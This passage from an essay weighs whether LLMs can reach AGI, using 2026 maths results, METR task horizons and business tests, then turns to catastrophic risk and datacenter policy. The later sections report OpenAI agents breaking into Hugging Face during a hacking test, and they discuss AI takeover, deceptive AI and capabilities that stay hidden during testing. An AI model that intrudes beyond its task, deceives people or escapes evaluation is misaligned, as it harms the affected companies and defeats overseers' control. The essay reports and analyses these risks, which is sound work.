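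Even so, doubts about individual manuscripts aren't enough to dismiss the whole release. At publication, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted 127 solved problems with Lean code. Even if all the other results were wrong, those 127 would be a remarkable amount of new mathematics from one model. Sutton could reasonably say that proof checkers let models learn from consequences, as he recommends. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about the model's training for anyone to know how much of its ability came from that kind of practice.

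It is also unclear who chose the questions. Some are so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians doubt anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them, and suggested that the model posed some itself. OpenAI did not answer a magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model did part of the work that Roitblat says people always do for machines. OpenAI also hasn't published the problems the model failed to solve, which would help show the limits of its abilities.

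### Whether any proof contains a new idea

Mathematicians have given different answers, partly because they mean different things by a new idea. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro some open questions about sets of sums. The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research* describes how the model answered one by replacing part of a published proof with a tool that specialists already knew. The model then greatly improved a result by Isaac Rajagopal, an MIT student. Rajagopal called its first improvement a routine modification of his work, but said the key idea behind the second was "completely original" as far as he could tell. Gowers thought the result would make a reasonable chapter of a doctoral thesis, and noted that it built heavily on Rajagopal's ideas.

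The disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture more plausibly gave mathematicians a new technique. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and believed a suitably scaled grid was essentially the best arrangement. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model found a better one using a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. vzocca points out in *A Discovery by Accident?* that every technique in the proof already existed. But according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026), human researchers adapted the proof's central technique within a week to disprove another major conjecture. Mathematicians would normally call something they can reuse this way a new idea, even if it was built from existing techniques.

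The same question came up in August, when OpenAI published ten results by Astra. One concerned sofic groups, which are systems of symmetries that shuffles of finite sets can approximate. Specialists had been trying for years to settle whether all groups are sofic, and Astra proved that some are not. Scientific American reports that the proof's key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary."

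Older models could make some of these discoveries too. A mathematician got the public ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the unit-distance result, according to The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi reports that Sol and Claude Fable both proved the result about sofic groups in ordinary chats. These later successes are less impressive than the originals, because it helps to know that a problem has a solution within reach. They still suggest that some discoveries were held back because nobody had asked a model the right question. That fits Roitblat's emphasis on the person who asks, but it also means that sceptics had underrated the models.

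It is too early to say what the October manuscripts contain, because some are barely readable. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing AI slop. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, says in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers said that a person who had proved the result about the Riemann hypothesis would receive "an instant Fields Medal". He was judging the result's importance, and even a very important proof may not introduce a concept that others build on.

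Adamczewski and Bloom make a similar distinction. Bloom expected in advance that solutions to his chosen problems would very probably contain important new ideas, but they warn that a small change to a known method may solve even a famous problem. Astra expressed its disproof of the 1931 conjecture in terms of matrices. After reading it, Bloom reworked the argument in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found this more natural.

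These cases give strong evidence that models can combine known ideas in ways that experts had missed, and reasonable evidence that they sometimes produce techniques that experts count as new. The first finding is compatible with the views of TsviBT and Byrnes. They doubt that an LLM could come up with something like the concept of a matrix, which opened a subject and led people to ask questions they could not have asked before. No mathematician seems to have credited a model with such a concept yet. This supports their view only modestly, because such concepts are rare, people may need years to recognize them, and OpenAI mostly asked its model to solve stated problems.

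Many mathematicians think finding the right question is the harder part of their work. Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, says that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that Terence Tao argued in an October lecture that solving problems is only a means to broader ends. Optimists can answer that a model must also invent intermediate statements to write a long proof, and that nobody gave Astra its lemmas.

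### Tasks measured in hours

Most work doesn't come with a proof checker, and much of it takes longer than a test question. The research organization METR measures how long a task AI can handle by timing skilled people on the same tasks. It fits a curve to a model's results, which we can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is eight hours and b is 1, the model completes 80% of two-hour tasks and a third of 16-hour ones.

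In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so its chart can no longer be used to measure how fast the best models are improving. The tasks are also mostly software work with clear criteria for success.

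A long task need not involve any learning, as Byrnes's example of someone who has read code for a century suggests. A task might take a programmer eight hours because she must first spend six learning how an unfamiliar library works. A model that already knows the library from its training can do the same task without that learning. Optimists see models taking on steadily longer work and expect the trend to reach tasks that last weeks or months, but the trend alone doesn't show that models can learn as they work.

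METR's results don't yet cover work that depends on facts about one workplace, and his example is less convincing for that kind of work. A model couldn't learn from any amount of public code why one company's billing system fails every third month.

### Research and business without an answer key

In a test closer to ordinary research, Kirgis and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar result. People had supplied the questions, which were new to the models, but no program could check whether the agents' findings were good.

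This fits the view that models are much stronger where they can check their work. Two cases can't support much more than that, and authors may be harsh judges of other people's answers to their own questions. Both models are older than Astra. Repeating this with newer models, more papers and judges who didn't know which results came from AI would be far more informative.

The leading laboratories report greater success with their own research. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and that by August Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development, compared with under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading it. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, by which it means a system that can do well-defined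 tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

These reports probably reflect a real change, since the companies rely on the work. But the companies also have a commercial interest in making it sound impressive, and outsiders can't check their figures. In most of the work described, people set the direction. Such work may be enough for LLMs to help find a better learning algorithm, but it doesn't yet show that a model can decide which line of research is worth pursuing for a year.

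Running a business comes closer to the test that Byrnes proposed. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had models manage a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The better models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs in which it misread a delivery date or forgot an order and then stopped running the business coherently. The failures didn't coincide with the context window filling up, so a lack of memory space doesn't seem to explain them.

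The same year, Anthropic let Claude run a small real shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude found suppliers and took special orders but lost money, partly because it sold some goods below cost and let employees talk it into discounts. In a second phase, with newer models, better software and stricter procedures, the shop mostly stopped losing money. These results are old for this field, and current models would probably do better. Still, much of the improvement in the second phase came from engineers changing the model and its tools, not from the on-the-job learning Patel has in mind.

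### Forecasts that failed

Results since 2025 have overturned several claims made by sceptics. The clearest case is Roitblat's doubt that an LLM could find the insight needed to solve an unsolved problem, unless he defines insight so narrowly that most research mathematicians rarely have one. The new results in mathematics also removed a piece of evidence that both Ord and the November 2025 forum post had relied on, though the post's forecast about AGI could still come true.

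Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that AI might need far more actions than people to solve a game, even once it was able to solve it. But it now says that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works. Ruthenis's picture of LLM competence as scattered points is also hard to maintain, because the neighbourhoods around those points would have to include problems that experts had failed to solve for decades.

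Other sceptical claims, such as LeCun's about the physical world, have not been refuted, some because nobody has tested them. For example, nobody has yet tested Byrnes's prediction about the textbook of an unknown science. He described that test and the one about founding a company before Astra's results appeared, so it would be unfair to accuse him of changing his standard afterwards. TsviBT's claim about concepts is weaker, because mathematicians have no agreed way to tell a new concept from a clever combination of old ones, and a determined sceptic could describe almost any future proof as a combination.

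## What the disagreement implies for catastrophic risk

Byrnes is more convinced than most that language models can't form deep new concepts, but he doesn't conclude that people have little to fear from AI for a long time. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* he points out that the case for AI as a threat to human survival is much older than LLMs. The basic argument is that an AI far more capable than people could take control from them if it had goals they didn't intend, and that nobody yet knows how to give such an AI reliable goals. This applies to any sufficiently capable AI, whatever its design. Byrnes thought the blogger Sarah Constantin should have chosen a different title for a post explaining why she was not an "AI doomer", since she agreed that AGI would kill everyone by default and that preventing this might be impossible. Her disagreement was about timing, as she doubted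 that AGI would come soon from scaling LLMs.

AI also doesn't have to be AGI to do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in was far from a catastrophe, but it shows that agents can do damage without the lifelong learning that critics say LLMs lack. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, wrote in a 2026 update that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against current AI agents.

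If LLMs do become AGI, the first dangerous systems will probably resemble present ones. Developers will train them in large datacenters that only a few companies can afford, and each model will be somewhat more capable than the last. Researchers can then expect to learn something about next year's model by testing safety methods on this year's. The steps could still come quickly. *AI 2027* predicts that the world will change radically within months once AI automates AI research. Outsiders may also miss some steps, because companies use some models internally before releasing them, or never release them.

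### Byrnes's forecast of brain-like AGI

Byrnes expects AGI to learn roughly as the human brain does. In *Foom & Doom 1* he describes the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as more or less a single learning algorithm running on 100 million similar units. The instructions for building a brain fit into the human genome, so he infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which nobody has found yet. In June 2025 he guessed that AI based on this core would arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", though he stressed that nobody knows.

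Byrnes guesses that one consumer graphics card could train such an AI from scratch to human level, with a thousandth or less of the computing that developers used for LLMs in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so a thousandth would be 2 × 10^22. One commenter estimated that 3 × 10^23 operations cost about $200,000 in 2025, and at that price the run would cost about $13,000. Byrnes bases his guess on his views about what the brain computes and doesn't defend it in the essay.

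He also thinks it would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from an AI that looks unimpressive to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at figuring things out in nearly every field. A team of 15 could do 30 person-years of work in two years, which is about the longest he expects this stage to last. In the extreme case, a single training run would complete the whole step within a week. He says that in *AI 2027* the same step takes millions of person-years.

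Byrnes argues that an LLM gets much of its ability early, by imitating people, while a brain-like AI would have to start from nothing, as AlphaZero did. Most of the difficulty would be in getting it to do anything important that LLMs can't. By then it would have nearly everything it needed to overtake people. Byrnes therefore expects superintelligence to appear before anyone has put a weaker version to much use, in a world that looks much like today's. Unless researchers make a conceptual breakthrough first, he expects it to be deceptive and indifferent to whether people live or die.

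One objection is that if such a powerful method existed, somebody would have found it already, given how much money it would make. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare. But he notes that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases, and that a million-dollar prize has not produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which might still have an elegant one. He also thinks the brain shows that there is something left to find. These replies show that the method could exist undiscovered, but not that anyone will find it soon. According to a reply quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, the long failure to build brain-like AI is evidence that it is quite hard.

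Another objection is that LLM agents doing AI research will discover the new method. Byrnes expects LLMs to help only in the way that search engines and programming tools do, but the mathematical discoveries of 2026 make that comparison less convincing than it was when he wrote. He also isn't sure it matters who makes the discovery, because he is worried about what happens afterwards. But it could matter a great deal for policy. If the search requires thousands of LLM agents running in datacenters, governments can slow it by restricting the datacenters, and they will have a good idea of which companies might succeed.

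In the most detailed reply, a commenter argues that a crude version of the new method would come first. It would need perhaps 1,000 times as much computing as a human lifetime of learning, so developers would run it in large datacenters and combine it with LLMs. The commenter expects such a system to be automating much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The commenter also estimates, from AlphaZero's training, that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times more computing. That range alone isn't reassuring, since a small company could buy 300 graphics cards. It matters more how inefficient the method still is when it first becomes useful.

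Byrnes replies that people will make the method efficient while it still works only in toy demonstrations, and that few people will notice it until it beats LLMs at something important. He also doubts that adding imitation would help, because someone who automatically repeated whatever they heard would learn less than someone who said "huh?" when they didn't understand. Nobody has built an AI of this kind, so neither side has an example to cite. Byrnes's numbers deserve much less confidence than his basic point that other kinds of AI could be dangerous even if LLMs never become AGI.

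### Alexander: how long a new paradigm might take

The blogger Scott Alexander makes that basic point without assuming that the new AI would be cheap to train. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he accepts for the sake of argument that LLMs can't become AGI and asks how big a change would be needed. He thinks AGI will very likely still use neural networks, since the brain is one. LeCun objects to LLMs but not to deep learning, so on his view AGI may need an invention only about as big as the transformer.

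To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. In a common version of the rule, if the last breakthrough of a given size came t years ago, the chance of waiting more than r years for another is

t/(t + r).

In the first two rows of this table, the waits for a 25% and a 50% chance are Alexander's. The other figures come from the formula, with 2026 as the starting year.

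| Last breakthrough of the required size | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer neural network (1967) | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

He concludes that even people who think AGI needs another invention as big as deep learning should give it about a 25% chance of arriving within five years. Many people who expect LLMs to become AGI think it will take about five years.

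The result depends heavily on which past breakthrough one chooses, as the bottom row shows. The next big invention might not be the one AGI needs, and AGI might need two. Alexander thinks the rule probably overestimates the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown enormously and AI will increasingly help them. A commenter on Byrnes's essay more cautiously put the chance of AGI within a decade at about 20% if current progress fizzled out. Either estimate is high enough to support Alexander's main point that being sure LLMs will fail is no reason to be sure AGI is far away.

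He also argues that developers could scale up a new method faster than they scaled up the transformer. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computing power they need. He thinks they have little reason to take a risk on a new method while LLMs keep improving. If LLMs stopped improving, developers would spend a few months trying methods that had already been proposed, and progress would then continue at about the same rate. He therefore considers the LLM trend the best guide to future AI, even if LLMs never reach AGI.

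Byrnes disagrees, because he thinks the relation between computing power and performance in LLMs is irrelevant to a very different algorithm. Alexander also assumes that a workable proposal will be available when developers need one. That is plausible if LLMs need only a better way to store what they learn, but much less so if AGI depends on an idea that decades of brain research haven't produced.

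### Compute, testing and safety research

People who expect dangerous AI to need large datacenters have good reason to want them regulated. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario, recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander's post about the scenario, says the plan depends on joint regulation with China. The rules would mostly cover how companies use giant computing clusters. Companies would also have to publish their research, which would give them less reason to race for secret discoveries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a longer delay, potentially of decades, and includes a draft treaty.

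If Byrnes is right about the graphics card, these measures would gain much less time. Once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence, and he thinks knowing where the big datacenters are would help governments only marginally. He also thinks a pause on training very large models would probably be counterproductive if AGI won't be an LLM, because developers who couldn't scale up would put more effort into finding better algorithms. He would most like researchers to stop publishing ideas that could lead to AGI, although he admits that asking them to stop won't gain much time.

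A measure that helps on one view could do serious harm on the other. For example, public research makes it easier for governments to check one another if computing is the bottleneck, but it could show everyone how to build AGI if the bottleneck is a new algorithm. *AI 2040* tries to slow the development of new algorithms, but without restricting what researchers tell one another. Byrnes also complains that campaigns against LLMs can help the researchers he fears most, who want to replace LLMs with something more powerful. They can agree that LLMs are bad and present their own work as safer.

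Tests of present models are most informative if future systems are similar. They can also prevent more immediate harm, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were LLMs. But Byrnes warns that an AI that keeps learning might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later. This would also apply to an LLM with continual learning, the kind of system Patel expects. Such a system might still need datacenters that governments could monitor, but a test before release would no longer reveal everything it could do a year later.

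The two views also lead to different safety research. If AGI will be an LLM, researchers can study today's models and perhaps use them to help make their successors safe. Byrnes welcomes help from LLMs, but he expects that a brain-like AI good enough to contribute to safety research would find it much easier to invent superintelligence than to do that research. Researchers would therefore have to prepare before the new method looked important, by studying how brains produce motives and working out how to test such an AI in isolation. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance assume a smooth path from LLMs to superintelligence. If that is roughly right, the field is poorly prepared for the critics of LLMs being correct.

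### How much the dates depend on the answer

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, partly because forecasters mean different things by it. The prediction site Metaculus, for example, asks when a single system will be able to pass a demanding Turing test, assemble a model car, and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls this standard too strict about robotics and too lenient in not requiring long projects or new scientific insights. It adds that Metaculus forecasters seem unusually interested in AI.

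| Forecaster | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's median expert | A commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | A system that meets the site's standard | October 2032 |
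| Byrnes, June 2025 | Brain-like AI that reaches superintelligence | Probably 2030 to 2050 |

The AI Futures Project defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but much of its forecasting concerns an earlier milestone it calls the Automated Coder. This is AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In a later update, his colleague Brendan Halstead gave it a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030. These later forecasts assume that only technical difficulty slows AI down.

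One of the project's methods extrapolates how much AI speeds up programming. Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently doubles programmers' speed at the leading companies, that the gain (the speedup minus 1) doubles every five months, and that the milestone corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This calculation could be right about coding but be little help in predicting AGI, because if programming belongs to the chess half of Byrnes's imaginary test, LLMs could reach the milestone on schedule and still be unable to found a new science.

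Byrnes doesn't think current decisions depend much on whether superintelligence is five years away or 25, because people already plan 25 years ahead for climate change and retirement. The dates matter more for *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments have the infrastructure for their agreement in place by 2030. If AGI arrives in 2050 by way of a new algorithm, the two governments will have many more years to prepare, but controls on large datacenters may no longer be enough.
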